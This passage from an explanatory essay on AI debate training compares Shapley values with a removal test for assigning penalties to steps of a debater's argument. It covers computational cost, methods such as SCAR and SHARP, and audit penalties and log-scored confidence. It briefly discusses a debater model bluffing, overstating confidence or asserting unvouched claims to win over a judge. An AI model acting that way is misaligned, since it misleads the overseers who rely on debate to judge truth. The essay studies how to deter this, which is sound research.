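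The Shapley value, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, avoids both results. It charges each step the average amount by which that step raises the penalty when the steps are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. With two steps there are only two orders, as *Shapley-Coop* (2025) shows for a pair of cooperating agents. The step added second raises the penalty by 100 points in the case of the two true figures, and the step added first does so in the case of the two lies. Each step is first in one order and second in the other, so it is charged 50 points in both cases.

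| | Misleading only together | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with one step present | 0 | 100 |
| Penalty with both present | 100 | 100 |
| Removal test, charge to each step | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value, charge to each step | 50 | 50 |

For n steps, the charge to step i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of other steps, |S| is the number of steps in it, and v is the penalty that a transcript containing only those steps would receive. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains why it is considered fair: the charges add up to the total, steps that contribute equally are charged equally, and irrelevant steps are charged nothing. It is the only rule that satisfies the standard set of such conditions.

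If a judge would accept A's 50-step argument only with every step in place, the Shapley value gives each step a 2-point penalty, while the removal test gives each step 100 points, or 5,000 in total. But a fair split may still not teach A anything useful. In the case of the two true figures, a 50-point penalty on each makes A less likely to state either fact, even though the mistake was comparing different periods.

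### The price of a fair share

Calculating the shares exactly requires a verdict on every combination of steps. Ten steps have 1,024 combinations, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. Averaging over a random sample of orders requires fewer verdicts, but estimating each share in the 50-step argument to within about one point would still take nearly 200 orders, or some 10,000 partial transcripts. An auditor who already knows which claims are false can skip these calculations if one false claim is enough for the penalty, because the Shapley value then divides the 100 points equally among the false claims.

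Researchers who use Shapley values in training therefore use a model to produce the verdicts. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a response into words, phrases or sentences. A reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, then scores versions of the response with some of the parts blanked out. *SCAR* reduces the number of versions by grouping related parts and treating distant groups as single blocks. On tasks including summarisation and following instructions, training was faster and reached higher reward than with one score per response. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses Shapley values to allocate reward when a model produces several candidate answers.

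In a debate, a judge or a model trained on audits would have to score transcripts with parts missing. If the base rate is removed, A's next sentence draws a conclusion from a missing number, which may look worse than the original error. Zhang points out that the credit a step receives depends on what it is compared with. Removing the base rate leaves A's conclusion unsupported, while substituting the true rate reverses it, so the two comparisons can assign different amounts of blame.

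Some methods described as Shapley-based use the removal test in practice. *SHARP*, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner and several worker agents to answer questions with tools. The full Shapley calculation is intractable, according to the paper, so SHARP removes one worker at a time instead. If two workers each find the answer independently, this test gives both zero credit, though they still receive the reward that all agents share for the team's final answer. SHARP averaged 32.6 on four tests, compared with 30.8 for the best rival, but it also rewards valid tool calls, so the difference may not come from how it divides credit.

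### Penalising an argument that nobody can vouch for

Critics usually object that a whole-transcript penalty falls on sound steps. This objection is weaker in the RSA-2048 debate, because A had no grounds for any of its 50 claims. Forty-nine were true, but A would have asserted them just as confidently if they had been false. Making all 50 less likely teaches A not to assert what it doesn't know. Penalizing turn 1 of the drug debate wouldn't teach this, because A was accurately describing trials it knew about.

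Penalizing the whole transcript also penalizes the decision to make the argument, while giving each step a small share of the penalty doesn't. Another advantage of the rule proposed by Li and colleagues is that an opponent can apply it in every debate, since it depends only on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims. An ordinary loss may then be enough of a deterrent without a rare 100-point fine. But the debaters have to agree in advance on how subclaims combine, which they don't do in free-form debates.

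However, the penalty also discourages long honest arguments. A debater who makes 50 independent claims, each with a 99.8% chance of being true, has a 9.5% chance of making at least one false claim. With *qP* = 1, the expected penalty is 0.095 points, nearly fifty times the penalty for one such claim. A developer may want to discourage this risk when one error would overturn the conclusion. But when the steps are separate pieces of evidence and the conclusion would survive the loss of several, the penalty discourages the stable arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues want debaters to use.

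The auditor would also need to know whether A could vouch for its steps, which a transcript doesn't show. A might have known every figure in the drug debate except the base rate. One option is to make debaters state their confidence and to score it, as Barnes and Christiano did in some of their debates. Rewarding only the debater who came closer to the truth encourages debaters to overstate their confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% in 98% of cases. A logarithmic score punishes confident mistakes heavily, so saying 98% scores better on average (−0.10, against −0.18 for saying 99.99%).

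An audit could apply such a score to A's stated confidence in the conclusion, even if nobody found the false step. A debater who was 98% sure of each of 50 independent steps could honestly claim only 36% confidence that all of them were true. Admitting this would make the judge less likely to side with A, so the score would have to outweigh the advantage of bluffing. At a 1% audit rate, that again requires a large penalty.
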